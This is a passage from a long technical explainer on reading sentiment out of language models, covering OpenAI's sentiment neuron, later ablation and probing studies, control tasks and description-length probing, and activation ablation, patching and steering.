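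An L1 penalty reduces the number of labeled examples a classifier needs when most of its inputs are irrelevant. Most were probably irrelevant here, since most of what helps predict the next byte has nothing to do with opinion. The penalty did help when labels were scarce, and OpenAI reported in its announcement that the classifier used surprisingly few units. When the researchers checked how much each unit contributed, they found that one contributed noticeably more than the others.

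### What one number could do

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from movie reviews, the classifier using all 4,096 activations was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. With only 11 labeled sentences, the classifier matched an earlier network trained on 6,920, and with 232 it matched the combination of 30 models.

Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment unit alone on IMDB, a set of full-length movie reviews. They called a review favorable if the unit's final activation was above a cutoff. This was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% when they used all the units. They concluded that the unit contained almost all of the information about sentiment that the network retained.

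But an accuracy of 92.30% doesn't require much understanding of reviews. A supervised linear classifier that looks only at runs of up to three words had already scored 91.87% on IMDB. The unit could have reached its score by counting favorable and unfavorable phrases, much as the ideal predictor of the two-word reviews counts "good" and "bad".

The unit's activation gives some evidence that it does more than tally sentiment words. It shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", as a tally would. But in another of OpenAI's examples, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the activation drops after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. Perhaps the network delays part of the update until the phrase is complete, but this is a single example.

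Radford and colleagues also intervened on the network by holding the unit at 1 or −1 while it generated reviews. At 1 it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced a complaint about a blank package with no barcode. Unlike any probing result, this is evidence that the unit affects the model's predictions. But they illustrated the effect with ten samples and did not measure how often it worked. One of the samples with the unit held at −1 begins "Great little item." In a later version of the paper, submitted to a 2018 conference, they called the effect "noticeable" rather than "strong". They added that the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

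### Where the network did poorly

The network's advantage was mostly confined to sentiment in short texts. It scored 94.6% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, about the same as skip-thought vectors (93.7% for the better version) and below the best supervised model (95.5%). On a test of predicting how closely two sentences are related in meaning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings, compared with 0.86 for skip-thought vectors. The sentences in that test describe images and videos ("A sea turtle is hunting for fish") and are very different from product reviews. Even on SST, the network scored slightly below the best earlier result when the task was to grade sentiment more finely than favorable or unfavorable.

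Radford and colleagues found what they called a capacity ceiling when they tested their model on a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten labeled examples, and ten thousand times as many labels raised it by only a little over one percentage point. With all the labels, it reached 95.22%, compared with 95.64% for a linear classifier based on the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words.

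They offered three reasons for the ceiling. Yelp reviewers care about things like hospitality and location, which product reviews don't cover. A byte-level network also seems to focus on the last few sentences of a long review. And a linear classifier on top of a frozen network can only improve up to a point, however many labels it gets.

### Deleting the unit from the classifier

If almost all of the sentiment information were in one unit, a classifier trained without that unit should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, using the weights that OpenAI had released. They removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. They also trained one on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the percentage of texts each classifier got right. MR contains sentences from movie reviews, and CR contains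 customer reviews of products.

| Classifier's inputs | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit made almost no difference. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 percentage points without it, which is probably noise, because deleting a different unit that did barely better than chance on its own raised accuracy by 0.39 points, to 92.15%. That was the largest gain when Donnelly and Roegiest deleted every other unit in turn. Their suggestion that the sentiment unit hurts performance on SST therefore seems unwarranted.

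The table also shows that, of the four datasets, IMDB was where the single unit came closest to matching the full set. A classifier using only that unit made 11% more errors than one using all the units on IMDB, and 39% more on SST. The claim that one unit held almost all the sentiment information was based on the IMDB comparison and fits short reviews less well.

The rest of the sentiment information is spread widely. Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment unit alone. Only about 24 of the sets should have included that unit by chance, so its presence can't explain the result. They also removed units one by one, starting with those the full classifier weighted most heavily. On SST, accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit alone until only about 100 units were left.

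None of this contradicts the accuracy that Radford and colleagues measured for the single unit. A network for the two-word reviews could have one unit that holds the log-odds that the writer is pleased, another that holds the number of "good"s, and a third that holds the number of "bad"s. A classifier that sees only the log-odds does as well as possible, and so does one that sees only the two counts, because the log-odds is twice their difference. Combining the log-odds with the counts gains nothing over using either alone. Radford and colleagues saw that the other units added little and inferred that those units held little information about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because units with redundant information also add little. Their unit was nearly sufficient for classifying IMDB reviews, but it wasn't necessary.

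The comparison with 100 random units is also limited evidence against the sentiment neuron being unusual. A classifier with 100 inputs can use its labels to find a good weighted sum, so its success shows that sentiment is linearly readable from many parts of the state. A single unit that does nearly as well without any weighting is still unusual. In Donnelly and Roegiest's tests, some other single units rivaled the sentiment neuron, but many carried almost no information about sentiment.

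Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs but didn't change the language model, so the unit still worked normally while the network read each review. A recurrent network uses all of its units' outputs when it updates each of them, so the other 4,095 activations may carry traces of the sentiment unit's earlier values. To test whether the network depends on the unit, researchers would have to hold it at a neutral value while the network reads and measure how many more bits the network needs per byte. Neither team reported this experiment. The generated reviews show that setting the unit to an extreme value changes the output, but not how much the network relies on the unit when predicting ordinary text.

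### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest found a more serious problem for the idea that the network had learned the human concept. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST, the accuracy of the classifier that used all of the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the sentences are favorable, so the classifier was probably labeling nearly all of them favorable. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered accuracy to 72.16%. In the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word barely changed accuracy, but adding ten positive words cut it to 50.30%.

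The weakness arises partly because the classifier uses only the activations after the last byte, and Radford and colleagues described the unit as estimating the *local* sentiment of a review. When Donnelly and Roegiest instead averaged each unit's activations over the whole text, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word added. On unaltered text, the averages did worse than the final activations on the three datasets of short texts but slightly better on IMDB.

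A good predictor might well behave this way. If a writer's mood can change, as in the second version of the two-word reviews, recent words should count for more than old ones, and after "Wonderful" more praise is likely whatever came before. What the network needs for its next prediction may differ from what a person means by the opinion of the review. (A complaint that ends in "Wonderful" is also strange, and might even strike a reader as sarcastic. Donnelly and Roegiest did not test how people would label the altered sentences.)

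Some errors had nothing to do with the last word. Between 30% and 40% of the misclassified texts were ones the classifiers got wrong with both final activations and averages. Many of those that Donnelly and Roegiest looked at express an opinion indirectly. One describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others in a blender.

### Why a single unit, and whether it is general

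Any explanation of the result must cover both why the network tracked sentiment and why so much of that information ended up in one neuron. The usefulness of sentiment for prediction and the choice of training corpus are relevant only to the first question. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

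They suggested that the LSTM's gates might explain why sentiment is concentrated in one unit. Each unit's gates control how long its value lasts. A reviewer's opinion stays relevant for hundreds of bytes, while the spelling of the current word matters for only a few. If one unit represents the opinion, its gates can preserve it while the values of other units change. If the opinion were spread over many units that also tracked spelling, the gates couldn't so easily keep one and discard the other. Nobody has tested this explanation on the sentiment unit, but other LSTMs have similar units. Earlier research had found units that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traced long-distance agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs largely to two units.

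Other training runs also produced a sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues trained another network with nearly the same settings, and its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest found a sentiment unit in a network they trained themselves, and so did researchers at Nvidia, who published their code as *sentiment discovery*. In Nvidia's network, the unit alone scored 86.71% on SST, while a classifier with access to all the units used 107 of them and scored 91.27%.

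In both Nvidia's network and Donnelly and Roegiest's, the unit had the opposite sign, so high values meant an unfavorable review. This difference doesn't matter, because the network makes exactly the same predictions if we flip the signs of the unit's value, the weights that feed into it and the weights applied to it. Training arrives at one sign or the other by chance.

All of these networks had the same architecture and learned from the same reviews. They show that the result is repeatable, but they can't separate the effects of the gates, the corpus and the prediction objective, so they are weak support for OpenAI's wider claim of a general property. OpenAI's announcement said the model performed worse the further a text was from a review, and left open whether training on a broader mix of text would work as well. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive,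 wrote more confidently that the sentiment neuron had shown a language model "undeniably" learning "semantics rather than just syntax". The network clearly tracked something related to meaning, but the experiments don't settle how far that went beyond the associations of particular words and phrases.

### Did better compression bring better sentiment?

Nvidia's attempt to speed up the training produced accidental evidence about compression. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the same kind of network on the same reviews with 128 GPUs and cut the training time from a month to four hours. To do this, they had the network process many more reviews before each weight update and tried different learning rates, which set the size of the updates. Some runs went badly, so networks with the same design and data compressed reviews to very different degrees.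 This table shows some of the runs that made one pass through the data, with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each network's activations.

| Bits per character on Amazon reviews | SST accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.110 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| 1.162 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| 1.218 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| 1.254 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| 1.280 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| 1.380 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 1.476 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

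Networks that compressed text much worse were also much worse for classifying sentiment. The compression argument predicts this, but a bad learning rate that damaged everything the network learned would have the same effect. Tracking sentiment probably accounts for only a small part of the loss, so most of the difference between 1.110 and 1.476 bits per character probably comes from other things, such as spelling and grammar. Among the well-trained networks, the relation mostly disappears. Puri and colleagues' best run with 4,096 units reached 1.090 bits per character after more passes through the data and scored 90.6% on SST, while OpenAI's original network scored 91.8% at 1.12.

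Larger networks did improve at both compression and sentiment classification. Puri and colleagues trained one with 8,192 units that reached 1.038 bits per character and 93.8% accuracy on SST. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, a follow-up from later in 2017, set most of the connections between units to zero, which made it possible to train LSTMs about five times as wide with the same number of weights. Compression improved slightly, from 1.059 to 1.048 bits per character, and the wide networks beat the dense ones on every sentiment dataset. On IMDB their error rate was 5.01%, against 7.12% for the original network. But a wider network also gives the classifier more activations, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of compression either. The classifiers in both studies also used the whole state, so the results don't show whether a single unit became a better measure of sentiment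 as compression improved.

### After recurrent networks

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks like the one that contained the sentiment neuron. In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) at Nvidia trained a transformer and a multiplicative LSTM on the Amazon reviews, then trained each further on labeled examples. The two scored nearly the same on SST, at 90.9% and 90.4%. On tweets labeled with eight emotions such as anger, joy and trust, the transformer did much better, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.61 against 0.44. The further training changed the networks' weights, so these scores don't show how much either network had learned about emotion from prediction alone.

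Nvidia has since retired *sentiment discovery* and now points to Megatron-LM, its newer software for training transformers. Transformers don't use LSTM gates to carry a state from one position to the next, so the proposed reason for finding sentiment in a single unit doesn't directly apply to them. Researchers studying transformers have mostly looked for sentiment along directions that combine many units.

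## Reading sentiment out of a model with probes

The Amazon review model had a single list of activations to probe. A transformer has one for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so a 32-layer model produces 1,600 lists for a 50-token review. Researchers have to choose among them or combine them.

### A probing experiment step by step

Researchers run labeled reviews through the frozen model and save each token's list of activations at one layer. Reviews differ in length, so the researchers then combine these lists into one list of fixed size, a step called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activations, which are the only ones that can reflect the whole text in a model that processes text from left to right. Mean pooling averages each activation over all the tokens, and max pooling takes its highest value. If an activation is 3, 0 and 0 across a three-token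 review, last-token pooling gives 0, mean pooling gives 1 and max pooling gives 3.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the pooled activations and converts the total, z, into the probability that the review is favorable, 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and 1.5 gives 0.82. Fitting adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the correct labels.

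Finally, the researchers test the probe on new reviews. If they also choose the layer and pooling method by accuracy, they should do so on a third set of reviews, separate from the training and test sets. Otherwise the test score will be the best of many and will partly reflect luck.

The weights of a fitted probe are a poor guide to where the model stores something. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that an L1 penalty selects arbitrarily among correlated inputs, so two probes can score equally well while using different units. This is especially likely for sentiment if transformers store it as redundantly as the Amazon review model did.

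### Where sentiment is readable in Llama models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed three of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They tried different layers, six pooling methods and twelve kinds of classifier. Three of their datasets contain movie reviews, and a fourth contains short texts labeled with one of six emotions, such as joy or fear. The table gives their highest reported accuracy (in percent) for each approach on SST, one of the movie-review datasets, and on the emotion dataset. Prompting means asking the model for the label directly.

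| Model | SST, last token | SST, other pooling | SST, prompting | Emotion, last token | Emotion, other pooling | Emotion, prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 93.52 | 94.50 | 72.10 | 68.30 | 78.80 | 34.75 |
| 3 billion | 95.22 | 95.94 | 91.54 | 69.40 | 82.20 | 46.45 |
| 8 billion | 95.33 | 96.05 | 93.41 | 68.85 | 86.85 | 56.05 |

Probes on the last token scored lower than probes on the best alternative. The gap was less than one percentage point on SST, whose texts are single sentences, but about three points on the longer IMDB reviews with the largest model (92.73% against 95.79%), and 10 to 18 points on emotions.

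Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is most readable in the middle layers. This describes the last-token probes well, but not all of the others. For the largest model on SST, the best probe used the mean, maximum and minimum of each activation over the whole text, and it worked best at layer 3 of 32. The same type of probe at layer 14 classified only one fewer of the 1,821 test sentences correctly. Pooling probably works in early layers because it collects evidence from every word, whereas the last token's activations contain that evidence only after several layers have moved it there.

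For emotions, the best probe on the largest model used activations from the lowest layer tested. These activations have gone through little processing and mostly reflect individual words, so the probe may have relied on vocabulary.

Their summary reports that probing outperforms prompting by up to 14%, but in their detailed results the gap depends mostly on the size of the model. On SST it was 22 points for the smallest model and less than 3 for the largest. The comparison also favors the probes, which learned from 6,920 labeled sentences, while the prompts included at most two examples. Still, the smallest model's activations clearly contained information about sentiment that the model failed to use when prompted. With one prompt, it scored exactly 50% on two of the datasets, the score it would get on balanced data by always giving the same answer.

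All of these models were also trained to follow instructions, but that training probably isn't what made sentiment readable. Probes on the smallest model scored 94.50% on SST and 94.00% on IMDB, and probes on a version of it without instruction training scored 93.08% and 94.45%.

### How much of sentiment lies along one direction

Favorable and unfavorable reviews usually differ in topic and style as well as opinion, and a probe can pick up any of these differences. To control for this, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared texts about the same events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invented neutral events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and gave each one a good and a bad outcome. It then wrote eight descriptions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four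 for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The researchers kept 221 events, for a total of 3,536 texts.

They ran the texts through a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model with 7 or 8 billion weights each. For every pair of texts with the same event and the same tone or audience, they subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction without fitting a classifier, and tested it on 33 other events.

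The average difference for the new events pointed almost the same way as the shared direction. The median cosine between them was 0.953 to 0.975, depending on the model and the pooling. But for a typical single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, which means the two were about 57 to 65 degrees apart.

Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies from event to event. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part with length 1 and a remainder with squared length 3, and the remainders for different events point in unrelated directions. The shared part then makes up a quarter of each difference's squared length. Averaging over 33 events shrinks the remainder's squared length to 3/33, or about 0.09, so the cosine between the average and the shared part is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. The average can therefore align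 closely with the shared part even when most of each difference lies in other directions.

Part of the remainder is systematic. Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each difference, averaged what was left for each tone, and assigned the remainders for new events to the nearest average. They repeated this with shuffled tone labels to see how well the method did by chance. The real labels beat the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone, and by 5 to 33 for audience. Because the two texts in a pair have the same tone, subtracting one from the other should largely cancel the tone itself and leave its effect on how a text expresses approval or disapproval. These margins show that tone and audience affect the remainder, but they don't measure their share of it.

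A linear probe can still work well under these conditions, because it needs only one direction that separates favorable from unfavorable texts. Differences in other directions matter only if they blur that separation. But removing or measuring one direction may miss much of how a model represents a positive or negative text. The main uncertainty is whether the proportions would be similar for ordinary writing, since GPT-4o wrote all of the paired texts. Du and colleagues also tried 40 sentences written by a person, but only to test a direction for tone.

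### A map of emotions

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used probes to measure how far apart a model places different emotions. They took Reddit comments that people had labeled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each. They kept the activations for the comments the models got right and trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish each pair of emotions. The more accurately a probe told two emotions apart, the greater the distance they assigned to the pair. They then drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions for each layer using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the gaps between them match the assigned distances as closely as possible.

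The emotions roughly formed a V, with neutral near the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Psychologists have described a similar shape in people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The ratings take this shape because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber rotated and scaled their maps to fit published human ratings, then checked how often a map with shuffled emotion labels fit just as well. The real map fit significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. When they repeated the study with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it did so in 34 of 80 layers.

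But valence and arousal describe only a small part of how Gemma's 20 emotions differ. By one common measure, the distances among the emotions were spread over about 17 dimensions. Choi and Weber also found some curvature. A method that follows curved surfaces could unroll the V and order the emotions better in one dimension, but it barely helped with two or more. They conclude that linear methods are a good approximation.

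The maps describe only the comments whose emotion the models named correctly, which were just 14% to 21% of the total. The prompt also asked for the emotion, so the activations may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. Maps based on the angles between average activations looked similar, so the probes probably didn't create the pattern.

### Probes that memorize

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with probes that label each word's part of speech, such as noun or adjective, using activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so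 a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was right 97.3% of the time on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels but only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labeling of words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given.

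Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making the word easier to identify.

A control task needs to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. Random labels for whole reviews wouldn't help much with sentiment, because memorizing them doesn't help a probe label new reviews. A closer match would give each word a random score and label each review by whether its total is positive. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a shortcut based on position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let the model reach the right answer directly. Early activations succeed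 more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

Control tasks rest on the weak assumption that the activations can't contain the random labels, so only the probe could have learned them. Activations that identify a word also contain what a probe needs to look up its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption because its own method scored 74.48% on random labels. That score made the method look like the least selective in the comparison, although an earlier test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

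High selectivity is evidence against memorization, but a selective probe for sentiment could still be detecting the topic of a review if people mostly complain about some products and praise others. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the probed property, which goes too far if another property tends to occur with it.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

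Accuracy also doesn't show how much effort a probe needed to reach its score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. For example, a sender might know the sentiment labels of 1,000 reviews, while a receiver has only the model's activations for them. If favorable and unfavorable reviews are equally common, sending the labels without using the activations takes 1,000 bits.

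The sender can do better by sending the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. The first t labels take t × log2 K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Each later label takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gives to the correct label. For example, if the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 300 take 0.5 bits each, and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. If the probe learned more slowly and the middle block needed 0.9 bits per label, the total would be 490 bits, even though the final probe was just as good.

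This is a practical version of the label compression in Sutskever's argument. Voita and Titov also tried a second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. The table shows their results for ELMo with the block method, using Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech labels. Code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits). The code would take about 5,100 kilobits if all 45 labels were treated as equally likely.

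| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the code was shorter for real labels than for random ones, which suggests that the vectors encode grammar better than random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest the opposite, because the probe was more accurate on the random labels. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse which of the two layers had the higher accuracy, but the first always had the shorter code.

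### What an untrained network already contains

Chance is too low a baseline for judging a probe, because probes can do well even on untrained networks. According to *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023), Conneau and colleagues reached 80.7% on SST in 2017 by fitting a linear probe to a recurrent network with random weights. Random weights mix the words' contributions without erasing them, and a probe trained on labels can recover much of that information. The size of the network also matters. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random networks generally worked better than averages of word vectors, and that randomly projecting word vectors into more dimensions gave a much stronger baseline.

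*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some locations in its brain seemed to respond because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The AI version used BERT, an older Google language model, with all of its weights randomized. On 300 sentences from IMDB, some directions in its activations correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe did better than chance. According to the paper, a standard statistical correction should remove these weak correlations. Harder cases arise when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the model and reporting how much better the trained one does.

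Accuracy can understate the gain from training. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. When Voita and Titov randomized the layers above ELMo's word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

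Untrained networks do well because containing information about sentiment is a weak requirement. No network, trained or not, can add to what a review reveals about the writer's opinion, and any network that keeps different reviews distinguishable preserves all of that information. Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the activations of such a network. If a network stored each review in encrypted form, its activations would still contain all the information about sentiment, but a linear probe would do no better than guessing.

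Training can make the information easier to read. The network learns weights that reflect how people use words, and it can use them to combine scattered clues into a number that a simple readout recovers, like the log-odds in the two-word reviews.

Voita and Titov point out that the average number of bits a probe saves per label can't exceed the mutual information between the activations and the labels, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the labels. So if a probe saves 0.6 bits per label, at least 0.6 bits are present in the activations. Even when a probe saves nothing, the information might be there for a different probe to find.

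### Sentiment or vocabulary?

A probe could also score well just by detecting words like "wonderful". Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with models trained to classify sentiment, but not with word counts or untrained networks. Counts of short phrases alone can reach about 92% on IMDB, so accuracies around 95% are limited evidence that the probes detect anything more.

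Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did include a word-based baseline. They probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on short descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of ten emotions. Some descriptions name the emotion or come close, like "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion". Others only imply it, like "Passing of my mother", which is labeled "devastated". The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier based on weighted word counts and 10% for guessing. The word-count classifier achieved more than four-fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

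Even the remaining nine points could come from better knowledge of individual words rather than an understanding of whole situations. The word-count classifier had to learn which words go with which emotions from 3,200 descriptions, while the probe drew on a language model that had already learned from its training text that tornadoes are frightening.

A stronger test uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran such a test on a different property, the capabilities an AI system would need to carry out a user's request. Probes got all three parts of the answer right on 60.45% of 220 requests with misleading wording. Classifiers that used only the text, including one based on sentence embeddings from another neural network, got all three right on 36% to 39%. Reviews with phrases like "not bad" or "hardly a masterpiece" could test sentiment probes in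 the same way.

Researchers can use sarcasm to keep the words the same and change only the context. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which describes a robot whose facial expressions follow a language model's activations, tests 200 sarcastic remarks. Each remark quotes positive words after a description of something going wrong. In a matched version, the same words follow good news and are sincere. The valence readout at the main positive word, such as "well", was 0.22 lower on average in the sarcastic version. Since the word was identical, the readout must depend on context. But the bad news might have lowered the readout at later words even if the model didn't detect sarcasm. Testing sincere praise after equally bad news would help separate these explanations.

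### New kinds of text

If a probe relies on something that merely accompanies the property in one collection of texts, it should do worse on a collection where the two don't occur together. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found such a drop in probes that predict how well language learners write. On new texts from the collections used for training, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. On other collections, their advantage shrank to 0.043. The study attributes the drop to the probes fitting the topic and language of the texts. Middle layers of the larger models gave the best results on familiar collections but lost more accuracy than expected on unfamiliar ones, so the layer that works best on one collection may not be the best for reading the property in general.

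Di Palma and colleagues studied positive and negative sentiment only in movie reviews, and they acknowledge that they didn't try financial, medical or social media texts. The sentiment of a word can depend on the subject. For example, "unpredictable" is usually praise for a film's plot but not for a car's brakes, so training a probe on movie reviews and testing it on car reviews, without refitting it, would be more informative than another test on movies.

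## Changing the sentiment direction to see whether the model uses it

Probes can't show whether a model uses the sentiment information in its activations. Researchers test that by changing the activations while the model runs, usually through ablation, activation patching or steering.

### Three ways to intervene

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 2 and 1 on a favorable review, and the sentiment direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The readout is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The weights form a vector of length 1, so adding them to the activations raises the readout by 1.

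Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the sentiment direction. In this example, it subtracts twice the weights, which leaves activations of 0.8 and −0.6 and a readout of 0. The part at right angles to the direction stays the same. If the model then classifies reviews less accurately, it was probably using information along that direction.

Activation patching replaces a value from one text with the corresponding value from another. Suppose the readout is −1 on an unfavorable review. To give the favorable review the same readout, researchers subtract the weights three times from its activations, which become 0.2 and −1.4. If the model now calls the favorable review unfavorable, the readout affects its answer. Researchers can also replace all the activations at a position instead of changing them along a single direction.

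Steering adds the same amount to the activations whatever the text. Adding 1.5 times the weights gives activations of 2.9 and 2.2 and a readout of 3.5. Radford and colleagues did something similar when they held their sentiment unit at 1 or −1. A steered readout can be far higher than any that occurs on real text, so steering shows what a model can respond to, which may differ from what it normally uses.

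### Why the size of the change matters

A large enough change to the activations will damage a model's output whatever the direction of the change, so researchers need to compare their intervention with an equally large one that has nothing to do with sentiment. This is easy for steering, because they can add a random vector of the same length.

A fair comparison with a random direction is harder to make for ablation. Matching the lengths of the arrows doesn't help, because ablation removes the whole readout whatever the arrow's length. The size of the change depends on how large the readout was. In a layer with 1,000 units, removing a random direction removes on average a thousandth of the activations' squared length, while a direction derived from real activations can easily account for several percent. In that case, removing one random direction disturbs the activations much less than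 removing one sentiment direction.

Random directions are also weak controls because they don't reflect how activations vary across real texts. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. The first draws random directions from the eight along which activations vary most. The second computes a direction from the same pairs of texts as the real one but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference. For sentiment, this would mean subtracting bad from good in some pairs and good from bad in others, so that most of the sentiment cancels out. The result may still point partly along the real direction by chance.

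Steering can pass demanding tests of this kind. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that directions computed from contrasting examples of a behavior shifted that behavior by 0.124 on the study's scale. Three kinds of control had almost no effect: random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the original directions did.

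Showing that a direction has a larger effect than random directions doesn't establish what it controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured the average effect of steering relative to random directions of equal length. The effect was 4.94 with the original encoding of the answers and about 0 when the researchers reversed the encoding. A sentiment direction could likewise affect "positive" as an answer to a question rather than the model's estimate of what the reviewer thought.

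### Information that a model can do without

Experiments on grammar give the clearest evidence that a model can contain readable information without using it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They removed information about various grammatical properties from its last layer and checked whether it still predicted words correctly.

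Ablating one direction usually isn't enough to remove a property, because a probe may still be able to read it along other directions. So they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives all accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

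| Property | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
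| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

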